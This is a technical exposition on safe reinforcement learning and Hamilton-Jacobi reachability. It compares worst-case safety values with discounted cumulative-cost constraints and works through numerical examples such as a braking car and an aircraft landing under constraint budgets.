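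Mitchell and colleagues proved that the solution of such an equation identifies the backward reachable set, which contains the states from which the opponent can force the system into a given target set within a given time. In safety problems the target is the set of failures. (Their sign convention is reversed, so a value of at most zero means unsafe.)

The existing theory covered games that score only the final state, so an evader could pass through a collision and still end the game in a safe state. Mitchell and colleagues therefore let the pursuer freeze the motion at any instant. The pursuer's best choice is to freeze it at the evader's worst moment, which makes the final score equal to the maximum over time.

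One test of the method used two vehicles with fixed speeds and limited turning rates, where one tries to come within a set distance of the other. Three numbers describe their relative position and heading, and the exact boundary of the unsafe set is known from theory. Measured against about 240,000 points on that boundary, the computed boundary had an average error of less than 3% of a grid cell and a maximum error of about one cell. In another test, on about 1,600 examples from air traffic over northern California and Nevada, the method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

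In 2026 Hirsch and colleagues found that the theorem lacks a condition needed at states whose value is exactly zero. In their counterexample, the state drifts steadily towards a single-point obstacle. The opponent pushes sideways with force +1 or −1 but nothing in between, and the controller can push with any force from −1 to +1. The opponent can steer the state arbitrarily close to the point by switching direction very quickly, so the value is zero.

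But the opponent's pushes cannot cancel exactly at every moment. The controller waits until the state is slightly off course, then pushes it further in that direction with full force, and the opponent can never bring it back. The controller therefore always avoids the obstacle, although the theorem classifies the starting state as unsafe. The problem goes away if the opponent can also use any force between −1 and +1.

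Hirsch and colleagues also require that touching the limit count as a failure. If h = 0 counts as safe, only a value strictly below zero guarantees safety against an opponent. They add that these issues should not immediately concern practitioners, who can keep a small distance from the boundary anyway.

Avoiding failure is one of several tasks that this theory covers. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) lists five standard ones, including reaching a goal by a deadline and reaching it without violating a constraint on the way. Each task scores trajectories differently, but the value is always the score under the best control against the worst disturbance, and its sign indicates whether the task can be achieved.

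Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, connected this work to reinforcement learning. They argued that reinforcement learning had in practice dealt only with sums over time, which are unsuitable for reasoning about safety. A discounted version of the recursion let standard learning algorithms estimate a worst-case value instead. They worked with the optimal value, but Yu and colleagues extended the recursion to arbitrary policies, making it possible to measure the safety of a policy that also pursues reward.

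### What the margin and the state must contain

The kernel depends only on where h is positive, so it would be the same if the margin were −1 in every safe state and +1 in every violating one. But V_h* would then be −1 at 30 metres, which would not show how much slack the car has. At 20 metres it would be +1 whether or not the driver brakes, so we could not use it to choose the less harmful action.

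Magnitudes need particular care when h combines several constraints. Suppose h is the larger of a distance violation in metres and a tilt violation in degrees. A robot that must violate one of them would treat one degree of excess tilt as equal to one metre of intrusion. Switching from degrees to radians would leave the kernel unchanged but reverse many of the robot's choices about which constraint to violate.

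The state must contain everything that affects future margins. At 20 metres, V_h* is +5 if the car is travelling at 20 m/s but −13.75 if it is travelling at 10 m/s, so the state must include speed as well as position. The same problem arises when an agent must learn how slippery the road is while driving. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) defines its safety values on an information space, which describes both the agent's physical situation and what it has learned so far.

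Extending the state also lets the worst-case value handle an undiscounted budget. Yu and colleagues suggest adding the remaining budget to the state and setting h to minus that amount. A robot with 10 units of charge that uses 3, 4 and 5 units on three legs of a trip has 10, 7, 3 and then −2 units left. The values of h are −10, −7, −3 and +2, so V_h = 2, the amount by which the robot exceeds its budget. Each budget adds one dimension to the state.

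### Why grids fail and learning takes over

A grid solver stores one value per grid point and applies the recursion, or its continuous-time version, until the values converge. With 100 points along each dimension, every added dimension multiplies the memory needed by 100. The car's two dimensions need 10,000 values, six dimensions need a trillion, or 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each, and eighteen dimensions would need 10³⁶ values.

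This explains why the practical limit on the number of dimensions has barely moved. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could solve problems with up to three dimensions interactively, and described problems with four or five as slow but feasible. In 2022, *A Tree Structure Approach to Reachability Analysis* put the typical limit on standard computers at four.

Some methods exploit structure in the problem. *A Tree Structure Approach to Reachability Analysis* follows points outwards from the target set and discards those in the interior, since only boundary points can produce the next boundary. Others split a large system into smaller ones and solve each separately. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) notes that grid methods are still often intractable when the parts of a high-dimensional system interact. Sum-of-squares programming, an optimisation method based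 on polynomials, is also intractable for exact solutions in higher dimensions, according to *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots.

A neural network can represent the value without storing a number for every grid point. The DeepReach method trains such a network by penalising it wherever it fails to satisfy the differential equation. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* that this enforces the equation only locally.

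Reinforcement learning instead uses the transitions an agent experiences, so it needs no equations of motion. After each step from s to s', the agent computes the target max{h(s), V_h(s')} from its current estimate and moves V_h(s) part of the way towards it. Suppose the estimate for the car at 20 metres is −10, and the estimate for the state half a second later is +5. The target is max{−20, +5} = +5, and a learning rate of 0.1 changes the estimate from −10 to −8.5. In this way, a violation found late in a trajectory raises the estimates for the states that lead to it. To learn the optimal value, the agent keeps an estimate for each action in each state and uses the smallest one at s' in the target.

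Fisac and colleagues checked values learned this way against analytic and grid solutions for small problems, then applied the approach to simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists later results with 112-dimensional states, mostly lidar readings, and with camera images.

Most of the work on these larger systems does not include an adversarial disturbance. In the survey's table, the methods that learn without a model assume deterministic dynamics, random dynamics or unfamiliar environments. Every entry with an adversarial disturbance relies on a model of the system, and none has more than 10 dimensions.

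A learned value function also can't be checked for accuracy the way Mitchell and colleagues could check theirs. Their grid solver doesn't guarantee that its errors are cautious either, but they could compare its output with an exact boundary and refine the grid where necessary. No grid can provide a reference solution for a system with 112 dimensions. If the network estimates −0.5 metres for a state and its error may be as large as 1 metre, the state may be unsafe even though the estimate is negative.

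## Where the two measures agree and where they rank trajectories differently

With a budget of zero, the two measures impose the same constraint for any cost that is zero in safe states and positive in violating ones, such as the indicator or the hinge cost. Ganai and colleagues (2023) prove that V_c(s) = 0 if and only if the policy is persistently safe from s. The discounted sum has no negative terms and every weight γ^t is positive, so it is zero only if the cost is zero at every step. V_c(s) = 0 and V_h(s) ≤ 0 therefore define the same feasible set.

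Sun, Kim and How (2020) use this fact in *FISAR* to defend cumulative constraints. They point out that any limit that applies at every step of a finite episode can be rewritten as a limit on a sum, by counting the steps that break it and requiring the count to be at most zero. A sum can therefore express a hard constraint, and the two measures differ only when the budget is positive or when the value must show more than whether the limit was broken.

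### The braking car under both measures

The table gives the optimal values for the car at 20 m/s, with the hinge cost, half-second steps, γ = 0.99 and recording until the car stops. Full braking minimises both values.

| Distance to the line (m) | Worst-case value V_h* | Cumulative cost value V_c* |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −15 | 0 |
| 30 | −5 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | +1 | 0.95 |
| 20 | +5 | 9.57 |
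| 15 | +10 | 24.96 |

Both values put the boundary of the viability kernel at 25 metres. Inside the kernel, V_c* is zero everywhere, while V_h* gives the number of metres to spare.

This matters once a neural network estimates the values. If the estimate of V_h may be wrong by a metre, the designer can require V_h ≤ −1 to allow for the error. V_c never falls below zero, so the designer can't set an equivalent requirement and would have to move the line a metre closer and train again. Small positive estimates of V_c are also hard to interpret. A value of 0.07 might be estimation error, or it might be a 10-metre violation 500 steps away.

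### How far one value bounds the other

Let x_t = max{h(s_t), 0} be the violation at step t of a single trajectory, and let M be the largest of these. Then, for every t,

γ^t x_t ≤ x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + … ≤ M/(1 − γ).

The first inequality holds because the term for step t is one of the non-negative terms in the sum. The second holds because no violation exceeds M and the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). The first is an equality for a trajectory whose only violation is at step t, and the second is an equality for a trajectory that violates by M at every step, so neither can be improved in general.

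The first inequality implies that a discounted budget d limits the violation at step t to d/γ^t. With d = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.1 metres at the start, 0.27 metres at step 100, 15 metres at step 500 and more than 2 kilometres at step 1,000.

A limit d on the expected discounted cost also gives only a weak bound on the probability of late violations. With the indicator cost, any trajectory that violates the constraint by step T has a discounted cost of at least γ^T. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative random quantity reaches a given positive level is at most its expectation divided by that level. The probability of a violation by step T is therefore at most d/γ^T.

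With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 0.027 through step 100. It exceeds 1 after step 458 and reaches 232 at step 1,000, so it no longer limits the probability of a violation. This is not only because the bound is loose, since a policy that is certain to violate the constraint once, at step 459, is within the budget.

Guaranteeing a violation probability of at most 1% through step 1,000 would require a budget of 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0000004. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as a trade-off, set by the discount factor, between the level of safety and how long it lasts. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) shows that tightening the constraint enough preserves a chosen safety probability, but only up to a chosen horizon. A discount factor closer to 1 allows a much larger budget. At γ = 0.9999, a budget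 of 0.009 gives the same guarantee.

Without discounting, the horizon no longer weakens the bound, but the budget can be too strict. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) compares a problem that limits the probability of any violation in an episode to δ with one that limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ. Every policy that satisfies the second limit also satisfies the first, but some policies satisfy only the first.

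For example, suppose a robot violates the safety constraint in 1% of its episodes, for 50 steps each time. It meets a 1% limit on the violation probability, but its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.5, fifty times the corresponding budget of 0.01. To meet that budget, it could violate the constraint in at most one episode in 5,000.

Chen and colleagues show that using the stricter limit loses at most λδT/(T + 1) in reward, where T is the last step and λ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier of the stricter problem, measured per unit of the average share of safe steps. With λ = 200 and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 units of reward. At δ = 0 the two problems coincide, which is the zero-budget equivalence. But the bound need not shrink in proportion to δ, because λ depends on δ and reflects how hard the limit is to meet.

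Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also conclude, in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that a constraint on a suitable cumulative cost can imply a limit on the violation probability, but that the two constraints are not equivalent. Their training method therefore accepts a limit on that probability directly.

### Four trajectories

The four trajectories below separate the effects of size, duration and timing. All use the hinge cost, and the discounted sums use γ = 0.99.

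| Trajectory | Violations | Plain sum | Discounted sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at step 5 | 10 | 9.5 | 10 |
| B | 0.1 at each of the first 1,000 steps | 100 | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| C | 10 at step 500 | 10 | 0.07 | 10 |
| D | 10 at step 5, then 9 at every later step | infinite | 857 | 10 |

The discounted sum ranks trajectory C best, followed by A, B and D. The maximum ranks B best by a wide margin, with the other three tied.

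The two measures rank A and B in opposite orders because a sum lets many small violations outweigh a large one. Whether that is appropriate depends on the harm. If the numbers are metres past a line painted in front of a wall, B may touch nothing at 10 centimetres past the line while A hits the wall, so the maximum gives the sensible ranking. If they are doses of a toxin above a recommended limit, and the body doesn't clear it, B delivers ten times as much as A, so the undiscounted sum gives the right ranking. The discounted sum makes them almost equal, so it fits neither case well.

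Trajectories A and C contain the same violation, but it occurs 495 steps later in C. The delay divides the discounted sum by 145 and leaves the undiscounted sum and the maximum unchanged. A budget of 1 on the discounted sum would therefore allow C but not A.

This discounting is reasonable if it represents a 1% chance that the episode ends at each step. An agent then reaches step 500 in only 0.66% of episodes, and the discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* notes this equivalence between discounting and a random, geometrically distributed horizon. But γ = 0.99 then implies that episodes last about 100 steps on average. Designers usually pick γ to make learning work, and a robot on a 1,000-step mission does reach step 500, so the 0.66% weight does not match its chance of getting there.

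The maximum does not reflect how much worse D is than A. D never returns to safety, and its discounted sum is 90 times A's, but its worst moment is no worse than A's.

No trajectory in the table satisfies V_h ≤ 0, and none has a discounted sum of zero. The rankings therefore matter only to someone who tolerates some violation or who is choosing among policies when none is safe.

### Testing the objection to averaging

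Yu and colleagues object that an expected cumulative cost spreads the danger of a single state over the whole trajectory, and trajectory C is the most extreme example of this.

The objection applies only to positive budgets, because a budget of zero allows no cost at any step. Ganai and colleagues also criticize cost budgets, but they keep the discounted cumulative cost V_c as their measure and require it to be zero from every starting state inside the viability kernel.

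One reason designers choose a positive budget is that starting states may lie outside the kernel. If the braking car starts 20 metres from the line in one episode out of a hundred, no policy can bring the average V_c below about 0.096, so no policy can meet an average budget of zero. Another reason is that a budget of zero rules out strict satisfaction of the constraint, which the usual guarantee for Lagrangian training requires. Yu and colleagues complain that the choice of a positive budget rests on engineering intuition and varies from task to task. The budgets people use in practice therefore often hide danger, even though summing costs doesn't inherently do so.

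Sun and colleagues argue that in some problems the designer wants to allow a positive total cost. For example, a player in a video game can take a certain number of hits before losing. They consider it infeasible to divide this allowance among the time steps, because one can't know in advance which steps may contain a hit. They are right about any division fixed in advance, but a limit can instead depend on the hits taken so far. The budget translations below rely on such a limit.

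### Testing the objections to the maximum

Ganai and colleagues object to training on V_h because it gives a weak learning signal, permits unlimited violations below the peak, and does not ensure that an agent returns to safety when it can.

In an example of the first, a policy has violations of 0, 2, 10, 6, 6 and 0 over six steps. An update reduces the violations after the peak, so the sequence becomes 0, 2, 10, 1, 0 and 0. The table gives the values at each step before and after the update.

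| Step | Violation | V_h | V_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 → 0 | 10 → 10 | 23.4 → 12.8 |
| 1 | 2 → 2 | 10 → 10 | 23.6 → 12.9 |
| 2 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 10 | 21.8 → 11.0 |
| 3 | 6 → 1 | 6 → 1 | 11.9 → 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 → 0 | 6 → 0 | 6.0 → 0 |
| 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Measured from the starting state, V_c falls by almost half and V_h doesn't change, so a learner that uses only V_h at that state would have no reason to keep the improvement. Measured from steps 3 and 4, however, V_h reflects the full improvement. The learner can therefore detect it if some episodes start in states like those at steps 3 and 4, but not if every episode starts at step 0.

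For safe trajectories, V_h has the advantage. From 30 metres, V_h is −5 for a driver who brakes at once and 0 for one who waits a quarter of a second, while V_c is zero for both. The version of V_h that Ganai and colleagues criticise lacks this advantage because their h is zero in every safe state.

Trajectory D illustrates the second objection. Once a violation of size 10 is unavoidable, a policy can add any number of violations of size 10 or less without changing V_h at the start. The objection does not apply inside the kernel, because V_h ≤ 0 rules out violations of any size.

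Recovery is the most serious problem. Suppose a robot that must stay dry is standing in 5 centimetres of water, and h is the water depth in centimetres, or zero on land. If the water gets steadily shallower towards the shore, walking out and standing still forever both have a worst value of 5. Here the agent can still break the tie by choosing the action with the smallest next value V_h*(s'), which is 4 if the next step towards the shore is 4 centimetres deep.

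Now suppose the only way out crosses water 6 centimetres deep. Leaving has a worst value of 6 and staying has a worst value of 5, so an agent that minimises V_h stays in the water forever. No tie-breaking rule helps, because the two values are not tied.

The discounted sum usually ranks the options correctly in this case. At γ = 0.99, staying has a discounted cost of 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500, while leaving has a discounted cost of 382 if the crossing takes 100 steps. Ganai and colleagues prove more generally that, in deterministic systems, if some policy can bring the agent back into its feasible set, then a policy that minimises V_c also does so, provided γ is close enough to 1.

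If the crossing takes 200 steps, leaving has a discounted cumulative cost of 519, and an agent that minimises V_c at γ = 0.99 also stays in the water. It leaves only if the crossing takes at most 178 steps. For any given crossing, a large enough γ makes the agent leave, but a designer who doesn't know how long recovery takes can't tell whether a particular γ is large enough.

The objections to the maximum therefore apply mainly outside the kernel, where some violation is certain and the agent can only limit the damage. The objection to averaging applies mainly when an agent could have stayed safe but its budget allows violations.

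### Carrying the budget in the state

Some of the conflict disappears if the agent tracks the cost it has already accumulated. For undiscounted budgets, Yu and colleagues suggest including the remaining budget in the state and setting h to minus that amount. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) provides a discounted counterpart. It relies on the fact that a non-negative cost can never reduce the accumulated total, so a trajectory stays within its total budget d if and only if it is within budget at every step. This turns one constraint on the total into a constraint on each state. If costs could be negative, a trajectory could exceed its budget and later return within it, and the equivalence would fail.

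With discounting, the remaining budget z starts at d and changes by

z' = (z − c)/γ.

Dividing by γ rescales the remaining budget z so that the next cost always has weight 1. The agent can then use the same rule at every step without tracking how many steps have passed. For a budget of 10, γ = 0.9 and costs of 3, 4 and 5, z goes from 10 to 7.78, then 4.20, then −0.89. The negative value shows that the trajectory is over budget, which matches its discounted total of 3 + 3.6 + 4.05 = 10.65.

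Dividing by γ also makes any unused budget grow at each step. At γ = 0.99, an agent that starts with a budget of 10 and has no violations for 500 steps has 1,522 units left. It could then be 10 metres over the line at every later step and use only 1,000 of them. The discounted budget permits this even without the augmented state, which only makes it easier to see.

Debt grows in the same way, so on an endless trajectory that overspends even slightly, the remaining budget z falls towards minus infinity. V_h with h = −z would then be infinite. Its sign would still be correct, but its size would no longer measure the overspend. Sootla and colleagues use only the sign of z. Their agent minimises a task cost, which they keep unchanged while z ≥ 0 and replace with infinity, or in practice a large number n, once z is negative.

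For any finite penalty n, the result is an ordinary Markov decision process with its own Bellman equation, so any standard algorithm can train on it. Under mild conditions, the optimal values provably converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. The best policy depends on the remaining budget z as well as the state s. A driver with budget left can act differently in the same place from one who has none, and a policy trained with many starting budgets can work for all of them. But if n is too small, exceeding the budget may still yield a higher return.

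This method also changes the problem, because Sootla and colleagues limit the total of every run, with probability 1, whereas an ordinary constrained Markov decision process limits the average over runs. With a budget of 1, the courier from the earlier example could no longer take the fast route on any trip. According to *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), the augmented state is also useful for averaged budgets. The paper proposes adjusting the starting budget during training to reduce violations while the agent is still learning. One of its two methods adjusts the budget with a classical feedback controller, and the other learns how to adjust it.

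Wachi and colleagues use the remaining budget to relate several of the formulations in their survey:

- A limit on the total cost of every run becomes a limit on the cost at every step of every run, equal to the budget remaining at that step.
- A limit on the expected total becomes a limit on the expected cost at each step, equal to the expected remaining budget.
- A limit on the violation probability has no exact translation of this kind. They replace it with the stricter limit on the expected number of unsafe steps.

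When a limit on the expected total cost is translated into a limit at each step, the step limit depends on the cost the policy incurred earlier, averaged over runs, so nobody can check it from the current state. Because of the averaging, a low-cost run can also offset a high-cost one. The agent can check the constraint as it goes only if the limit applies to the total cost of every run.

The maximum cost along a trajectory can also be written as a sum. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) includes the largest cost so far in the state and replaces each new cost with the amount, if any, by which it exceeds that maximum. Costs of 2, 6, 4 and 10 become increases of 2, 4, 0 and 4, which add up to the maximum, 10. An algorithm built for cumulative costs can then limit the expected maximum.

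The charges add up to exactly the worst violation only when there is no discounting. At γ = 0.99 they total 9.84, and a record violation at step 500 would add almost nothing. The translation also keeps the worst-case measure's weak signal, because reducing the violation of 4 to zero changes none of the charges.

### Limits that an agent may break for a while

Some limits may be broken, but only for a limited time. In an emergency, for example, a battery may run hotter than its maker recommends, though this shortens its life. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (Mballo, Lee and Tomlin, 2025) handles such cases by combining a maximum and a total. Its controller must reach a target within a fixed time, even under the worst disturbance. It must never break the hard constraint, but it may break the soft constraint for up to Q seconds in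 total, provided it satisfies that constraint on arrival.

Their value function is the largest of four numbers: the worst hard violation on the way, the soft violation on arrival, the time spent in soft violation minus the time budget Q, and the distance to the target. The task is possible when this value is at most zero. To compute it, they add a variable for the remaining budget, which starts at Q and falls by one second for every second in soft violation.

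Like an undiscounted indicator cost, the budget counts the time spent above the soft limit, regardless of the size of the violation. The hard constraint caps that size. For the four trajectories above, a hard limit of 12 and a soft allowance of ten steps would admit A and C and reject B and D. A designer who considers B's small violations harmless could raise the soft limit to 0.2, which would also admit B.

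Mballo and colleagues prove that a budget of Q = 0 gives exactly the set of states that standard reachability analysis finds when both constraints are hard. This continuous-time version of the zero-budget equivalence depends on continuous motion, because a trajectory that leaves the permitted region must then spend some time outside it. Zero seconds in violation therefore means no violation. They also show that increasing Q never removes a state from the set. Each state thus has a smallest sufficient budget, which ranks starting states by how long the controller may need to violate the soft constraint.

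The clock makes the problem harder to compute because it starts abruptly when the trajectory crosses the soft limit. The value function can therefore jump, a case the standard theory doesn't cover. Mballo and colleagues replace the abrupt start with a steep ramp, which counts very small violations at a reduced rate. The approximate value approaches the true one as the ramp steepens. They derive a correction that makes the computed set conservative, but it takes too much computation to evaluate at every grid point. Their examples use a small fixed correction instead and assume that any exceptions are negligible, so for positive budgets the computed sets are not strictly guaranteed to be conservative.

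In the first example, a vehicle has one second to land from a height of up to 18 metres in unpredictable wind. Its speed may never exceed 15 m/s and should stay below 10 m/s. With Q = 0, the computed set matched the standard set to within a grid cell. For budgets of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, the researchers simulated a landing from a state on the edge of each set. All three landings succeeded under the worst wind, and each used exactly its full budget.

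The second example is a passenger jet that loses its engines just before landing and has 10 seconds to touch down. Its speed must stay between 61 and 83 m/s, and the recommended range is 66 to 78 m/s. Above about 22 metres, the analysis finds no landing that is sure to succeed within the recommended range, but it does find one if the pilot may leave that range for a while. An analysis that treated both ranges as hard limits would classify those heights as unsafe. Including the budget takes more computation because it adds a fourth dimension to a three-dimensional grid.

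## What discounting does to the worst-case value

Most learning methods add a discount factor to the safety recursion V_h(s) = max{h(s), V_h(s')} because the update is not a contraction without one. Discounting makes the value easier to learn but also changes it. Under the most common version, a state can be rated safe even though a violation is certain.

### Why the undiscounted recursion is hard to learn from

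Suppose a car is parked 5 metres short of the line and never moves again. Its next state is its current state, so the recursion becomes V = max{−5, V}. The true value, −5, solves this equation, but so does every larger number. Similarly, any large enough constant solves the recursion over a whole state space.

The true value V_h is the smallest solution. Any solution W satisfies W(s) ≥ h(s) and W(s) ≥ W(s'). Applying these inequalities along the trajectory shows that W(s) is at least as large as every margin from s onward, and therefore at least V_h(s). An exact solver that starts from h increases its estimate until it reaches the true value.

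A neural network lacks this protection because training it on one state also shifts its estimates for others. If its estimate for the parked car drifts up to +2, the next training target is max{−5, +2} = +2. This matches the wrong estimate, so data from that state will never correct it. The recursion also passes the error back to every state that leads there.

In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) warn about these self-reinforcing errors. They start every estimate below the lowest possible margin, and they train two networks and use the lower of their two estimates in each target.

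### The discounted safety recursion

Fisac and colleagues (2019) proposed the recursion

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), V(s')}.

For the parked car, −5 is now the only solution. At γ = 0.99, one update changes a mistaken estimate of +2 to −0.05 + 1.98 = 1.93, and each update shrinks the error by 1%.

For each γ below 1, the update is a contraction and so has exactly one solution. If two guesses V and W differ by at most ε in every state, then max{h(s), V(s')} and max{h(s), W(s')} also differ by at most ε, because taking the maximum with the same number never widens a gap. The update multiplies this maximum by γ and adds (1 − γ)h(s), which is the same for both guesses, so the results differ by at most γε. The same bound holds when the agent chooses the action with the smallest V(s'), because changing every candidate by at most ε changes their minimum by at most ε.

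The proof covers exact updates, but a neural network only approximates each new guess. El-Hajj and colleagues point out that an update followed by such an approximation need not be a contraction, and they leave open whether the combined procedure converges.

Chen and colleagues describe γ as the probability that the episode continues. The episode ends in the current state with probability 1 − γ, and the score is then h(s). Otherwise, the score is the larger of h(s) and the value of the next state.

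This is close, but not equal, to the expected worst margin before a random ending. Suppose an agent passes through states with margins 0 and −10, then stays in a state with margin +10. At γ = 0.9, the expected worst margin is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The recursion gives 10 for the last state, −1 + 9 = 8 for the middle one and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for the first. Its result is lower because it scores an episode that ends in the middle state as −10, although the worst margin in that episode was 0.

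### A weighted average of margins

For a deterministic trajectory with margins h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, we can unroll the recursion. If h₀ is the larger term in the first maximum, the value is (1 − γ)h₀ + γh₀ = h₀. Otherwise it is (1 − γ)h₀ + γV(s₁), and the same comparison arises at s₁. Let τ be the step at which the present margin is finally the larger term. Since each maximum picks the better option, the value is the largest result over all possible stopping times:

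V(s₀) = max over τ of { (1 − γ)[h₀ + γh₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) h_(τ−1)] + γ^τ h_τ }.

The weights add up to 1, so the discounted value V is a weighted average of the margins up to τ. It therefore can't exceed the largest margin on the trajectory, which is the true worst-case value. It is also at least the present margin h₀, because τ = 0 is one of the options.

If the discounted value is positive, at least one margin must be positive, so a violation lies ahead. A negative value does not guarantee safety, because many safe margins early on can outweigh a later violation. The set of states with V ≤ 0 contains the whole feasible set but, even with no estimation error, may also contain states from which a violation is unavoidable.

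Suppose the margin is −1 at every step until a violation of +1 at step N. Then V = −(1 − γ^N) + γ^N = 2γ^N − 1, which is positive only if γ^N is greater than one half. The state therefore looks safe if the violation is more than 68 steps away at γ = 0.99, or more than 13 steps away at γ = 0.95.

The 68-step limit depends on the margins as well as on γ. If the margin is −m until a violation of size x at step N, the value is positive only if γ^N > m/(m + x). More clearance before the violation therefore lowers the limit. For a robot that keeps 20 metres clear of a wall and then intrudes by 1 metre, the limit at γ = 0.99 is 4 steps.

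Putting a lower limit on h lets more distant violations make the discounted value positive. If h never goes below −0.1, a violation of +1 does so from up to 238 steps away at γ = 0.99. But 10 centimetres of clearance then counts the same as 10 metres. At the extreme, h is zero in every safe state, as in the work of Ganai and colleagues, and any violation ahead makes the discounted value positive, however far away it is.

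Another option is to lower the threshold. If margins never go below −1, a violation of +1 within 100 steps gives a value of at least 2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ − 1 = −0.27. Treating every state with V ≥ −0.27 as unsafe catches all of these violations, but it also rejects safe states with little clearance.

### The braking car at different discount factors

The car in the earlier example travels at 20 m/s and brakes fully from 20 metres away. With steps of 0.1 seconds, its margin is h_k = −20 + 2k − 0.04k² until the car stops at step 25. The margin then stays at +5, which is the true worst-case value.

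The margin never falls along this trajectory, so stopping early never raises the average. Rearranging the weighted average gives

V = h₀ + γ(h₁ − h₀) + γ²(h₂ − h₁) + …,

which is the present margin plus the discounted later increases. Starting further from the line lowers every margin by the same amount and leaves the increases unchanged. Each extra metre of distance therefore lowers V by one metre, which makes it easy to find the shortest distance with a safe rating.

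| Discount factor | Value at 20 m | Shortest distance rated safe (m) | Rounds to cut an error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −8.3 | 11.7 | 22 |
| 0.95 | −3.4 | 16.6 | 45 |
| 0.98 | +1.1 | 21.1 | 114 |
| 0.99 | +2.9 | 22.9 | 230 |
| 0.999 | +4.8 | 24.8 | 2,302 |
| 1 | +5 | 25 | no guarantee |

At γ = 0.9, a car 11.7 metres from the line is rated safe, although it would cross the line at more than 14 m/s even with full braking. When the car starts 20 metres away, the value turns positive only after 0.9 seconds, about half a second before the car crosses the line.

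The last column gives the number of exact updates that guarantee a tenfold reduction in error. Values of γ closer to 1 are more accurate but need many more updates. Fisac and colleagues begin training with a lower γ and raise it towards 1, so that early estimates settle quickly and later ones are less biased.

The right discount factor also depends on the length of a time step. With half-second steps, γ = 0.9 gives −0.03 at 20 metres instead of −8.3, because the car stops after 5 steps instead of 25. If the controller is made to run five times as fast, replacing γ with its fifth root, about 0.979 here, keeps the discounting per second the same.

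### Discounting inside the maximum

Another approach is to discount each margin before taking the maximum:

V(s) = max{ h(s₀), γh(s₁), γ²h(s₂), … }.

El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) build on a value of this kind that Choi and colleagues introduced in 2021. For a fixed policy, this value satisfies V(s) = max{h(s), γV(s')}. The right-hand side defines an operator that is also a contraction with factor γ, by nearly the same argument as before.

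Every weight γ^t is positive, so discounting never changes the sign of a margin. V is therefore positive exactly when the trajectory violates the constraint at some point, whatever the value of γ. For the car at 20 metres and γ = 0.9, the largest term is 0.9²⁰ × 4 = 0.49, which has the correct sign, whereas Fisac and colleagues' recursion gives −8.3.

The drawback is that every safe state now has the same value. Suppose the car stops 5 metres short of the line and stays there. Its discounted margins, −5γ^t, approach 0 from below, so their least upper bound is 0. The same is true of any endless trajectory that stays safe with bounded margins, so a car with 20 metres of clearance and one with 20 centimetres both get a value of 0.

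This leaves no room for estimation error. If a network outputs +0.001 when the true value is 0, it classifies a safe state as unsafe. Raising the threshold to 0.01 would remove that false alarm, but at γ = 0.95 it would also miss any violation of size 1 that is at least 90 steps away. A finite horizon makes the safe values negative again, but only slightly. At γ = 0.9 and a horizon of 100 steps, the car that stops 5 metres short has a value of about −0.0001.

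El-Hajj and colleagues do not discuss this loss of margin. They mostly study the reverse problem, in which an agent tries to reach a target and a negative value means it can. At one point they define the reachable states as those with V ≤ 0. Over an infinite horizon, states that cannot reach the target have a value of exactly 0, so this definition would include every state. Their later proposition requires V < 0, which gives the correct set.

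### How this compares with discounting a sum

The cumulative cost value V_c also uses γ, but there it changes only how much each violation counts, not which states have V_c = 0. The table compares the values for the braking car at γ = 0.9, with 0.1-second steps and the hinge cost. Once the car stops, it stays there.

| Distance to the line (m) | True worst-case value | Fisac and colleagues' recursion | Discount inside the maximum | Cumulative cost V_c |
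|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −5 | −18.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | +5 | −8.3 | 0.49 | 7.7 |
| 15 | +10 | −3.3 | 1.25 | 22.2 |

For a single violation, the last two columns both give γ^t times the violation's size. Both identify the doomed states correctly, but neither shows how much clearance a safe state has. Discounting inside the maximum therefore removes the main advantage of V_h over V_c, its information about safe states.

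Since sums easily preserve the boundary, an additive value is another way to compute reachable sets. Solanki and colleagues (2026) do this with a travel cost that accumulates along the trajectory. According to El-Hajj and colleagues, their formulation also preserves the reachable set and has a contractive update, but its value function is different.

There are conflicting descriptions of minimum discounted reward, an earlier method by Akametalu and colleagues. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues give its recursion as V = max{h, γV'}, minimised over actions, with h zero in safe states and positive elsewhere. In that form, V is zero exactly where the agent can stay in safe states forever, and positive everywhere else. El-Hajj and colleagues, however, write that the method only approximates the original reachable set.

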